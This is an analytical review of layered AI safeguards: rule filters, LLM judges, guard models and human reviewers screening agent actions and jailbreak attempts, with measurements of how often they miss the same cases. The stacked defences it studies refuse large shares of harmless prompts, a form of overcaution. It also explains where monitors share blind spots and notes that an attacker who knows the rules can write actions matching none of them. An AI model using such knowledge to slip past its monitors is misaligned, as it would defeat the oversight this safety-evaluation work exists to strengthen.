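According to Yang's labels, 560 of the actions should be blocked, 379 should be allowed and 180 deserve a warning. Misses are counted on the actions that should be blocked, and false alarms on those that should be allowed.

The rule layer comes from a program described in *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) that intercepts each action before it runs. The program checks an action against its 174 patterns in about two milliseconds, while a language model takes more than a second.

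The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Each judge read the proposed action, rated five kinds of risk and returned one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. A "warn" verdict still lets the action run, and a "review" verdict sends it to a person.

Yang hid the written description that came with each action because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the danger. Another judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, missed five of one set of 87 dangerous actions without the descriptions and none when Yang showed them.

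### Two kinds of pair

If referrals count as catches, the rules missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions (13.4%), and Haiku and Opus each missed 59 (10.5%). The rules and Opus missed the same seven actions (1.3%), close to the eight expected if their misses were independent. Haiku and Opus missed the same 29 (5.2%), compared with about six expected if theirs were independent.

Opus missed about half of the actions that Haiku missed, nearly five times its overall miss rate. The rules missed 12% of the actions that Opus missed, close to their overall rate. A developer who already uses Opus would gain far more from adding the rules than from adding Haiku, although Haiku is more accurate on its own.

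### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses the overlap as the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of harm. If P is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers is

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

This is the same as writing P = gⁿ, where P is the joint miss rate of n independent layers that each miss a share g. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so n is ln P/ln g = −2.96/−2.25, or about 1.3. For the rules and Opus, g is 0.119 and P is 0.0125, so n is 2.06. This is slightly above 2 because the rules and Opus missed fewer of the same actions than two independent layers would.

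The lowest possible value of n is 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates. Overlap is complete when the other layers also miss everything that the best layer misses. P is then the best layer's miss rate, and the floor is

ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g)

If one layer misses 1% and another misses 50%, the floor of n is 1.74. The pair could be rated at 1.74 layers even if the second layer added nothing, so n is hard to interpret without its floor.

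The table gives the results for all ten pairs. The numbers in brackets are the joint misses expected if the misses in each pair were independent, calculated from the published miss rates.

| Pair | Both missed, referral counted as a catch | Equivalent layers | Both missed, referral counted as a miss | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 (1.1) | 1.80 | 10 (7.7) | 1.88 |
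| Rules and Haiku | 9 (7.9) | 1.94 | 14 (10.6) | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 (7.9) | 2.06 | 7 (8.5) | 2.09 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 10 (12.7) | 2.13 | 14 (14.9) | 2.03 |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 (6.2) | 1.32 | 35 (8.3) | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 43 (10.0) | 1.28 | 52 (14.5) | 1.30 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 (10.0) | 1.21 | 53 (11.7) | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 6 (0.8) | 1.40 | 31 (7.5) | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 (0.8) | 1.40 | 27 (6.0) | 1.34 |
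| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 5 (1.4) | 1.57 | 32 (10.5) | 1.44 |

When referrals count as misses, a pair of judges amounts to between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, above floors of 1.02 to 1.17. The rules paired with one judge amount to between 1.86 and 2.09 layers, above floors of 1.01 to 1.09. All four judges together amount to only 1.65 layers. Adding the rules raises the total to 2.77, but that figure is based on only two actions that all five layers missed.

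Unlike Kohli's effective votes, n is calculated directly from the miss rate of a veto stack, but it also depends on how accurate the layers are. Haiku and Opus have a φ of 0.43. If two judges with the same φ each missed only 1% of dangerous actions, 0.44% of dangerous actions would get past both, and n would be about 1.18. Comparing n between stacks with very different miss rates can therefore mislead.

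When Yang repeated the measurements, pairs of judges still scored fewer layers than pairs that included the rules, even though the judges' miss rates changed a lot. Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 in one collection and 21 in another. In the second of these collections, with referrals counted as misses, pairs of judges scored 1.20 to 1.37 layers and pairs that included the rules scored 1.88 to 2.18.

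The repeat was needed partly because Anthropic's service had used Opus 4.8 to answer 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5. In 36 of those batches, only the log field naming the model showed the change. Developers who measure a stack without recording that field may not know which judge they tested.

### Judges from another company

Using judges from different companies helped little. With referrals counted as misses, GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude model gave 1.34 to 1.44 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude models. Even this small advantage is doubtful, because Yang took GPT-5.5's verdicts from an older collection that doesn't record the exact model version or settings.

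Yang therefore added a DeepSeek judge, recording the model version on every call, and tested it on 431 of the dangerous actions. Pairing it with another judge gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers, no better than pairing two Claude models. The lowest result was with GPT-5.5, even though different companies make the two models. Pairing the DeepSeek judge with the written rules gave 1.83 layers. Hossain and colleagues likewise found strong correlations between frontier judges from different companies.

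All five judges were general-purpose chat models, so Yang's results don't show whether a different kind of model would fail more independently. Some evidence from grading suggests it might not. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev.

Yang also looked for the cause of the judges' overlap. Disguised commands did not appear to explain it, since two judges jointly missed them less often than plain ones. To test the difficulty effect, Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the layers outside the pair missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied the score and how Yang counted referrals. The rest could come from a weakness the judges share or from difficulty the score didn't capture.

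### What rules can and cannot recognise

A second report on the same program, also titled *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), suggests why judges catch much of what the rules miss. Some actions, such as deleting an entire file system, are dangerous whatever the reason for them, and a pattern can recognise the command. The danger of other actions depends on their purpose or destination. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief may run exactly the same command to read a stored password, so any pattern that blocks the thief also blocks the engineer.

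The rules catch most of what the judges miss, possibly because a pattern can match a dangerous command however routine it looks, while a judge may find an innocent reason for it. Yang's study did not test this explanation.

### Why individual accuracy misleads

Developers usually compare monitors by their individual miss rates, which can be a poor guide to how much each would add to a stack. With referrals counted as misses, GPT-5.5 missed 55 dangerous actions and the rules missed 78. The three Claude judges together missed 32. Adding GPT-5.5 to them reduces that to 19, while adding the rules instead reduces it to four.

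Improving a layer may also leave the stack no better. Yang tested an extra pack of rules for cloud accounts and related systems, which cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, from 78 to 62. But the pack stopped none of the dangerous actions that got past any combination of three judges. Nearly all of the improvement came on a set of actions that the original rules did not cover, and all four judges had already caught every action in that set that the new rules caught. The pack would still help a developer who relied on rules alone.

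The extra rules made the stack look worse by Yang's measure. On the same set of actions, the rules and GPT-5.5 fell from 1.96 to 1.71 equivalent layers, although the number of actions that both missed stayed at seven. The rules' own miss rate had fallen, so fewer joint misses would be expected if the two failed independently. The number of dangerous actions that a change newly stops is a better guide for choosing changes to a stack than whether the change raises n.

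Even a very weak layer may stop actions that other layers miss. A list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions but stopped two of the 32 that got past the Claude judges.

Combining rules and judges also causes more false alarms. In the first of the two program reports, Yang added a judge based on DeepSeek-V3 to the rules and kept the more severe verdict. By the published rates, dangerous actions that got through fell from 29 of 473 to 2, but safe actions that drew a warning, a referral or a block rose from 7 of 321 to 21.

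### Unfamiliar actions

The rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions overall, but the rate varied widely between sets of actions. On the 300 actions that Yang used to develop the rules, they missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones. On another 630, they missed 6.1%, but Yang had added rules after seeing some of those cases. On the remaining 189, which involve cloud services, databases and other areas that the rules weren't written for, they missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%. Even if it fails independently of the other layer, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses.

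The judges did unusually well on those 189 actions, which makes the rules and judges look more independent in the combined data. The published figures imply that Opus missed only one of the 87 dangerous actions in the unfamiliar set but 58 of the other 473. If the rules and Opus failed independently within each of those two groups, they should have missed about four actions together. Assuming independence across the combined data gives a prediction of eight, and the actual number was seven.

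The difference between seven and four could be due to chance, but the pattern was similar for the other judges. When Yang allowed for differences between the three sets of actions, all four pairings of the rules with a judge showed some positive association, though none was statistically significant. This is the situation Littlewood and Miller described, in which cases that are hard for one method are easy for another. The benefit is real for this mixture of actions, but a company whose agents do only one kind of work might see less of it.

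Yang also ran a formal test of independence, using criteria fixed before collecting the new Claude verdicts. The main criterion used the odds ratio, which is the odds that one layer misses an action the other missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the other caught. A ratio of 1 means independence, and Yang required the data to show that the true ratio lay between 0.5 and 2. No pairing of the rules with a judge passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the interval for the ratio ran from 0.31 to 10.02.

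All four pairs met a looser criterion, a φ below 0.30. Yang discarded that criterion because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also met it, even though their errors were clearly correlated. The evidence shows no detectable correlation between the rules and the judges, but it does not establish that they are independent.

### Data from other teams

The rules' and judges' misses overlapped more on a collection of risky commands from another team. Of the 558 commands that the rules and three Claude judges all assessed, the rules missed 431 and each judge missed 336 to 407, counting referrals as misses. To compare these results with the earlier ones, Yang rescaled n so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. Pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the original data. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19.

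The layers' low accuracy mattered more here than the overlap between their misses. The rules' misses and the best judge's misses add up to 209 more than the 558 commands tested, so both must have missed at least 209 of the same commands, or 37%.

Two layers that use different methods will still miss the same fault if neither checks for it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted one fault into each of 300 otherwise correct agent runs. Eight written rules missed 100 of the faults, and an AI judge told to check every step missed 43. If the two layers failed independently, about 14 faults would have been missed by both, but the published results imply that 41 were.

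In all 41 cases, the agent's reply made a promise that nothing in the record supported. The rules did not cover the reply, and the judge was given the reply but rarely checked it. Yang's formula gives this pair 1.31 equivalent layers, barely above its floor of 1.28. Mohammadi chose how many faults of each kind to include, and the judge was a fairly small older model, so the size of the overlap wouldn't carry over to a real support desk. But the same gap could appear wherever developers write rules and judge prompts from the same list of dangers.

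Yang's stack faced no attacker who adapted to it, unlike the seven-layer stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them, which would leave the judge as the only working layer. An n near 2 on a fixed set of actions therefore does not show that the stack would stop someone trying to defeat both layers.

### Counting a referral to a human

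GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, while the Claude judges referred between 2 and 17 and the rules referred 3. GPT-5.5 missed 8 actions (1.4%) if referrals count as catches, which makes it by far the most accurate judge, and 55 (9.8%) if they count as misses, which is close to Opus's rate.

Yang lists five conclusions that reversed when referrals counted as misses, though some are really changes of degree:

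- GPT-5.5 lost its large lead in accuracy.
- Its errors became about as correlated with the other judges' errors as theirs were with each other.
- The number of actions it added to the three Claude judges' catches fell from 21 to 13, because the other eight were referrals.
- Its apparent advantage as a judge from another company halved.
- Stacks of rules and a judge went from significantly beating pairs of judges in 6 of 12 comparisons to doing so in all 12.

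Each count is exact only if human reviewers stop all or none of the dangerous actions referred to them. If they stop a share r, GPT-5.5's effective number of misses is 8 + 47(1 − r). Yang had no data on human reviewers, but two other studies suggest possible values for r.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. If people refused the actions GPT-5.5 referred to them at the same rate, GPT-5.5 would effectively miss about 49 of Yang's actions, close to the total when every referral is counted as a miss.

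People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants without a software background supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. When participants had to approve every action, they let through about 40% of the overreaching ones, a rate inferred from the published figures. With r at 60%, GPT-5.5 would effectively miss about 27 actions.

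Neither study closely matches the work of a reviewer who checks actions referred by a judge. Anthropic's testers had no warning that the command was suspicious, and they weren't working on their own projects. Yan's participants faced far more overreach than most users would. A reviewer who saw only a few flagged actions, each with the judge's reasons, might do better than either group.

Anthropic's experiment also provides a rare measurement of how often people and a monitor miss the same commands. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that replaces most permission requests, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People caught only six (5%) of the 116 it missed, compared with 137 (15%) of those it blocked. Both missed 110, slightly more than the 100 expected if they failed independently. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the classifier's lead over people is too large for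 small flaws in the experiment to explain.

Reviewers also get worse as they handle more requests. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases and then tires. In the simulation, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the monitor referred everything, compared with 42% when it referred only the riskiest 64% of actions. These percentages follow from the assumed rate of tiring, so they are only illustrative. But the simulation shows why a developer can't score each layer's referrals separately, since a layer that refers many harmless actions makes the reviewer less reliable on every other layer's referrals too.

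Anthropic's coding agent avoids most referrals. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written rules first clear actions that can do little damage, such as reading a file, and the classifier checks the rest. Unlike Yang's rules, these rules are the first stage of a cascade, so the system misses any harmful action they wrongly clear. Anthropic therefore suspends users' own rules that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

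In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and prompts the user. If no user is available, the system ends the process, so an unanswered request can fairly count as a catch, though mistaken blocks then leave legitimate work unfinished.

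## A seven-layer safeguard stack measured in three ways

Yang found only one earlier study that had measured correlated failure inside a stack of safeguards. Yang used a fixed set of agent actions, while that study, by Alotaibi and Ahmed, tested seven safeguards with software that adapts its prompts to its target, as a determined attacker would. Alotaibi and Ahmed posted a first version in August 2026 and a heavily revised one in November.

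The safeguards were tested on two open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, which are much smaller and weaker than today's commercial models. Without safeguards, Vicuna gave a harmful answer in 74% of attempts and Llama-2 in 15%. Most of the useful results come from Vicuna, because Llama-2 gave too few harmful answers for precise comparisons.

### The seven safeguards

The table gives results for Vicuna with one safeguard at a time. The middle columns show, for two kinds of test, the share of attempts that ended in a harmful answer. Each figure in those columns covers 300 attempts, three for each of 100 harmful requests. The last column shows the share of 100 harmless prompts that went unanswered.

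| Safeguard | How it works | First test | Second test | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts with improbable runs of words | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads activations from an early layer of the generator | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | Reads activations from a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
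| Guard model | Llama Guard 3 reads the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds text that inclines the generator to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Gets answers to several altered copies of the prompt and returns one from the majority, whether that is to refuse or to comply | 65% | 19% | 20% |

In the first test, only the guard model made a large difference. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five layers left the rate within the margin of error of the rate with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the filters and probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, and at that setting they blocked almost none of the test prompts. The priming prompt changes what the generator reads and the aggregator changes which answer the user receives, but neither blocks prompts.

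A grading model decided which answers were harmful. One of the researchers also checked 618 answers, most of them hard to judge, and called 494 harmful, while the grading model called 402 harmful. Using the human labels raises the rates in the first test by up to six percentage points but doesn't change the conclusion drawn from the safeguards' correlations.

### Three ways to measure joint failure

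To check whether two layers fail together, a developer could test each one separately and compare the requests that got past them. This gives the overlap by request. Giving both layers identical prompts gives the overlap by prompt, which the joint miss formula requires. Testing the whole stack at once and counting the harmful answers gives the assembled rate.

These three measures are not interchangeable. The overlap by request can overstate joint failures, because two layers may fail on the same request but on different prompts, and each might have stopped the prompt that got past the other. It can also understate them, because the tests involve chance, and a request may get past one layer but not the other by luck. The overlap by prompt avoids both problems, but it covers only prompts that the software found while testing one layer or none. Someone facing the whole stack would look for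 prompts that get past every layer. The assembled rate covers that case but doesn't show which layers' failures overlap.

The correlation between the likelihood and token-anomaly filters depends heavily on how it is measured. By request, their φ was 0.60, which suggests that the second filter would stop a fair number of the attacks that the first missed. By prompt, φ was 0.98. From the separate tests, a developer would expect the pair to let through 65% of attacks, but when Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the two filters together, the pair let through 72%, the same as the likelihood filter alone.

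### The control with no safeguard

φ measured by request ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 for the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same test three times on Vicuna with no safeguard, and the correlations between those runs averaged 0.620. The high φ between safeguards is therefore not, on its own, strong evidence that they share blind spots.

Runs without a safeguard correlate because Vicuna readily answers some harmful requests and nearly always refuses others. The correlation is imperfect mainly because the search for prompts involves chance. The grader's inconsistency matters less, because its two sets of verdicts correlated at 0.926 when it judged the same answers twice.

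Five of the 15 pairs were above 0.620, the highest by only 0.026. The three control values ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so no pair is distinguishable from the control. The layers aren't independent, but the experiment provides no evidence that any two safeguards fail together because of something they share.

But the comparison is a weak test of shared blind spots, because five of the six safeguards in these pairs barely changed the outcome. A safeguard that blocks nothing amounts to another run with no safeguard, so two such safeguards should correlate at about the control's level whatever their design. The estimates are also imprecise. The typical 95% interval for one pair in one run was 0.34 wide, so the comparison could easily have missed an extra correlation of 0.1.

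The six pairs that include the guard model had a φ between 0.014 and 0.110. Values this low don't show that the layers fail independently, because the maximum possible φ is low when two layers have very different miss rates. The guard missed 3% and the likelihood filter missed 72%, which limits their φ to about 0.11. Their φ was 0.110, so nearly every request that got past the guard must also have got past the filter.

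The August version of the study did not measure how strongly two runs would correlate with no safeguard at all. It reported a φ between 0.30 and 0.75 for 15 pairs of safeguards, with each safeguard tested in a single run. The researchers took this as evidence that even safeguards with nothing in common fail together, though they already suspected that request difficulty explained most of the correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that an earlier version had used the same random choices in tests of different safeguards. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore have gone through almost the same test, which would have inflated their correlation.

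The control changed the explanation for the correlations, but they are still positive, so multiplying the layers' miss rates still underestimates the combined miss rate. Karne cites the August version for the claim that layers can fail together when an attacker adapts, which remains true. That version would no longer support a claim that particular safeguards share a weakness.

Repeating the control only once would have been misleading. After two runs, the control stood at 0.658 and no pair exceeded it, but after the third, five pairs were slightly above it. On Llama-2, the first two runs correlated at 0.504, again higher than any pair, and this would have looked like clear confirmation. The third run added two more correlations, 0.237 and 0.171. These three values are too far apart for the control to distinguish anything on Llama-2.

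### How much request difficulty explains

Alotaibi and Ahmed then estimated how much of the overlap comes from the difficulty effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for independently written programs. They scored each request by how often it drew a harmful answer with no safeguard. For each pair of safeguards, they calculated the partial correlation, the correlation that remains after controlling for that score. On Vicuna, the average correlation across the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the association. On Llama-2, it fell from 0.285 to 0.187, so difficulty accounted for 34%.

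The contrast between the two models may come partly from the difficulty score. With three runs, a request can only score zero, one third, two thirds or one. On Llama-2, successes were rare and varied a lot between runs, so the score measured difficulty less accurately and removed less of the correlation than an accurate measure would have. The 71% figure for Vicuna may also be too low, since a second method, which fits one statistical model to all the Vicuna results, put the share at 83%.

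The researchers had expected a different cause. Every safeguard in the stack surrounds the same generator, so a weakness in the generator's safety training could make them all fail at once. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't require it. Testing it would require keeping the safeguards fixed and changing the generator. If the explanation is right, the safeguards should fail together less often when the generator has more thorough safety training.

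### Identical prompts for every layer

To measure the overlap by prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed took 100 prompts from the test of each safeguard and 100 from the test with no safeguard, and gave all 800 to every safeguard. φ now ranged from 0.016 to 1.000.

The φ of 1.000 was between the likelihood filter and the early probe. Neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so their results were identical to each other and to those of an unprotected Vicuna. A developer who saw only the pair's φ might mistakenly blame a shared blind spot and replace one of them with a different design. The researchers therefore recommend including a run with no safeguard in any such comparison. Four of the seven safeguards passed on Vicuna's own answer to at least 770 of the prompts, while the guard model blocked 786.

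A high block rate can be just as misleading. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its results correlated at 0.965 with those of the unprotected model, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded. Karne's monitors had the same weakness, even without an adaptive attacker.

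These results come from one run, so there is no measure of how much they would vary if repeated.

### Testing the assembled stack

The prediction in the table is the share of requests that got past every layer in separate tests. All the figures come from the first kind of test.

| Stack | Predicted from separate tests | Best single layer | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers, Vicuna | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
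| Six layers without the guard model, Vicuna | 47.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters, Vicuna | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes, Vicuna | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt, Vicuna | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator, Vicuna | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Six layers without the guard model, Llama-2 | 1.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% |

The seven layers, including the guard model, let through 7 of 300 attempts, and the guard model alone let through 9. The difference is far too small to show that the other six layers added any protection. The test probably couldn't have shown much benefit from them anyway, because the guard model left so few attempts for them to catch.

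Without the guard, the other six layers together let through 57.3%, compared with 64.7% for the aggregator, the best single layer. In a simple comparison, that difference falls just short of statistical significance. If the improvement is real, it is less than half of what would be expected from the separate tests. No pair of layers outperformed the better of the two alone, and on Llama-2 all six together did no better than the priming prompt.

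In every stack where the guard did not dominate, the separate tests predicted a lower attack success rate than the researchers measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the layers, but chance in the tests could explain it too. Two runs with no safeguard each succeed on 74% of requests, but with a φ of 0.62, the joint miss formula gives only 67% for both succeeding. The same method would therefore show a seven-point drop from adding a second layer that does nothing. That is about the size of the gap for the likelihood and token-anomaly filters, which blocked almost nothing and so had little opportunity to interact. Six such runs would all succeed on roughly half of requests, so chance could account for the whole ten-point gap in the six-layer stack.

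Under either explanation, a developer has reason not to rely on separate tests, because a request that got past five layers and was stopped by the sixth may need only another attempt to succeed.

The August version reported the opposite for six layers, with 19% predicted and 0% measured. Between the versions, the researchers changed how they set the thresholds and how they ran the tests. As they said at the time, the 0% result showed only that one search had found nothing.

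### A second kind of test

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the separate tests on Vicuna with a different prompt-search method, which examined about a thirtieth as many candidates for each request. The success rate with no safeguard fell from 74% to 22%. The correlations led to the same conclusion. The control averaged 0.296, and the highest of the 15 pairs exceeded it by only 0.030. Difficulty explained 48% of the association.

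The attack success rate against the guard model rose from 3% in the first test to 19% in this one, with a 95% interval of 15% to 24%. Less effort can't explain the increase, so the guard's strength must depend on the kind of test. The researchers point out that 81% of attempts still failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no safeguard. These figures come from separate searches, so the comparison is rough, but it provides little evidence that the guard helped in this test. The priming prompt, which had achieved nothing in the first test, cut the rate to 7%.

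A developer relying on the first test would have kept the guard and dropped the priming prompt, while one relying on the second would have had reason to do the reverse. The correlations don't capture this benefit of layering, because two safeguards can protect against different kinds of attack even if their failures overlap under each one. The 2.3% figure for the full stack is also in doubt, because it comes only from the first kind of test.

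Layers tend to look more effective when the attacks aren't adapted to them. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of 15 defences against five attacks chosen for their success on unprotected models. Checking outputs with Llama Guard reduced attack success by 67.0%, and WildGuard reduced it by 70.8%. Together they reduced it by 83.7%. The reduction would have been around 90% if their misses were independent, although averages over several attacks don't multiply exactly. Two input guards followed by two output guards reduced success by 94.6% and added about half a second to each answer. Luo and Han acknowledge that choosing attacks this way may leave out ones aimed at particular defences.

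### False refusals in the assembled stack

With no safeguard, Vicuna refused 8 of the 100 harmless prompts. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of the prompts, but Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack refused 83.

The prediction of 60% already allows for overlap between the layers. If the layers had refused independently, the total would have been 81%. Much of the overlap is the 8% that Vicuna refuses on its own, since every safeguard's refusal rate includes those refusals. If all the layers share the same eight refusals and only their additional ones are independent, the expected total is about 68%.

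The assembled stack refused every prompt that any single layer had refused and another 23 that none had. According to the researchers, the extra refusals arise because the priming prompt and the aggregator change what the generator, Vicuna, does. Suppose someone asks a harmless question about knives. With only the priming prompt, Vicuna is a little more likely to refuse but still answers. With only the aggregator, it answers most of the altered copies, so the user gets an answer. With both, Vicuna receives the altered copies when it is already more likely to refuse, and if it refuses most of them, the aggregator returns a refusal. Adding up refusals from separate tests can't predict this refusal, because neither safeguard causes it alone.

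The guard model didn't cause the gap. Without it, the separate tests predicted a false refusal rate of 56%, but the six remaining layers together had a rate of 82%. Adding those six layers to the guard raised false refusals from 26% to 83% and reduced harmful answers only from 3.0% to 2.3%.

These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because each harmless prompt in the set is a counterpart to a harmful one. At a threshold where the middle probe blocks fewer than 2% of ordinary instructions, it blocks 26% of these prompts. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that look harmful, Vicuna alone refused 16%. The expected rate for the stack, based on the separate tests, was 90%, but it refused 99.5%, or all but two. Llama-2 refused 50% of the first set and 88% of the second without safeguards, and every prompt in both sets with all seven.

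Luo and Han found a similar interaction between two defences that modify the prompt. They measured usefulness by having a model compare answers to ordinary instructions. One modification reduced usefulness by 1.5% and the other by 6.7%. Together they reduced it by 9.7% in one order and 13.9% in the other, both more than the sum of their separate effects. The order that reduced usefulness more also stopped more attacks. Llama Guard and WildGuard, which are output guards and only block, reduced usefulness by 4.1% and 6.8% separately but by only 7.4% together. A developer can therefore use separate tests to estimate the combined loss of usefulness more safely for blocking layers than for layers that rewrite prompts.

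Adding layers can make a stack worse, even if they can only block, when the developer limits the stack's total false alarms. Karne stacked seven monitors and set their thresholds so that together they flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. Of 344 harmful requests that Gemma answered in one wording but refused in another, the stack missed 184, while the best single monitor missed 153 with the same limit on false alarms. The strongest monitor lost more catches by sharing the limit than the weaker ones added.

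## What one more layer costs and what it returns

Karne's seven monitors had to share a fixed limit on false alarms, and adding layers made that stack worse. A developer who can allow more false alarms has to decide whether one more layer prevents enough harm to justify the extra computing, delay and false alarms.

### The value of a second veto layer

The second layer's return per action is h·m·s·L, where h is the share of actions that are harmful, m is the first layer's miss rate, s is the chance that the second layer catches a harmful action the first one missed, and L is the average loss that such a catch prevents.

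On the cost side, let k be the second layer's computing cost per action, d the cost of the delay, f the share of harmless actions that only the second layer flags, and F the cost of each such flag. The layer pays for itself if

h·m·s·L > k + d + (1 − h)·f·F

Correlation between the layers' failures affects the return through s, the share of the first layer's misses that the second layer catches. In Yang's data, Haiku catches 89% of dangerous actions but only 51% of those that Opus misses, so using its overall catch rate for s would overstate its return by about three-quarters. The rules catch 87% overall and 88% of what Opus misses, so either rate gives nearly the same estimate for them.

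Estimating L also takes care, because harmful actions differ greatly in severity. Anthropic grades harm in coding sessions from 0, for something like overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for something like leaking a company's entire source code. L should be the average over only the harmful actions that the first layer misses and the second would catch.

Yang reports false alarms but no prices. Haiku wrongly flagged 18 of 379 harmless actions (4.7%), and the rules wrongly flagged 17 of the 246 harmless actions in two of the three sets (6.9%). *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) reports a price of $0.0003 per agent step for a judge using the small model GPT-4.1-mini, and counts written rules as free.

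A false alarm costs far more if a person has to review it. Zefr's professional moderators cost about 65 cents a video, which can stand in for the price of one review. When Anthropic's coding agent is blocked, it tries another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry, assumed here to cost 1 cent. The table shows how large L must be before each layer pays for itself behind Opus, ignoring delay.

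| Harmful share of actions | Second judge, a person reviews flags | Rules, a person reviews flags | Second judge, the agent retries | Rules, the agent retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $58 | $48 | $1.44 | $0.74 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $580 | $480 | $14 | $7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5,800 | $4,800 | $145 | $74 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $58,000 | $48,000 | $1,450 | $740 |

In the second row, 1,000 of a million actions are harmful and Opus misses 105 of them. A second judge catches 54 of those, and the rules catch 93. The second judge costs $300 to run, but reviewing its 47,000 false alarms costs about $31,000. The rules cost nothing to run, but reviews cost about $45,000. Even at the price of Claude Opus 4, which is 50 times higher in *StepShield*, running the second judge would cost only about half as much as reviewing its false alarms.

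The small gap between Haiku, the second judge, and the rules in the review columns isn't reliable. The calculation assumes that none of Haiku's false alarms repeat Opus's. If more than about a sixth of them do, Haiku breaks even at a lower loss than the rules. The rules' false alarms are nearly all new, since each of the four main judges shared at most one of the 17. When losses are large, though, the number of catches matters much more than the false alarms. At $10,000 per harmful action, the rules return about $884,000 per million actions after costs, and Haiku returns about $505,000.

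These averages can badly mislead a company with unusual traffic. On Yang's unfamiliar set of cloud and database actions, Opus missed one of 87 dangerous actions, and the rules missed it too. Adding the rules to Opus would have caught no more dangerous actions and, the published figures imply, wrongly flagged 13 of the 58 harmless ones, or about a fifth.

Adding a layer also helps less as the stack grows. Any three judges that include GPT-5.5 together let through only five of the 560 dangerous actions, counting referrals as catches, and the rules stop three of those five. The rules raise about as many new false alarms here as they do behind Opus alone, so the loss at which adding them breaks even is 17 times higher.

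Delay can cost more than computing. With five earlier steps as context, the judge in *StepShield* took 0.71 seconds per step. If a developer whose time costs $60 an hour is waiting, that delay costs 1.2 cents, or 40 times the price of the call. Two judges can run at once, and the second then adds delay only when it finishes last. Yang's program also reuses the earlier verdict when a request is identical, and sends the judge only the new text when an agent's record has been added to but not otherwise changed.

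### When a cheap first stage pays for itself

The first stage of a cascade saves money only if it costs less than the later work it avoids. If stage A costs c_A per case and settles a share a of cases, and stage B would cost c_B for each of those, then c_A must be less than a·c_B, or

a > c_A / c_B

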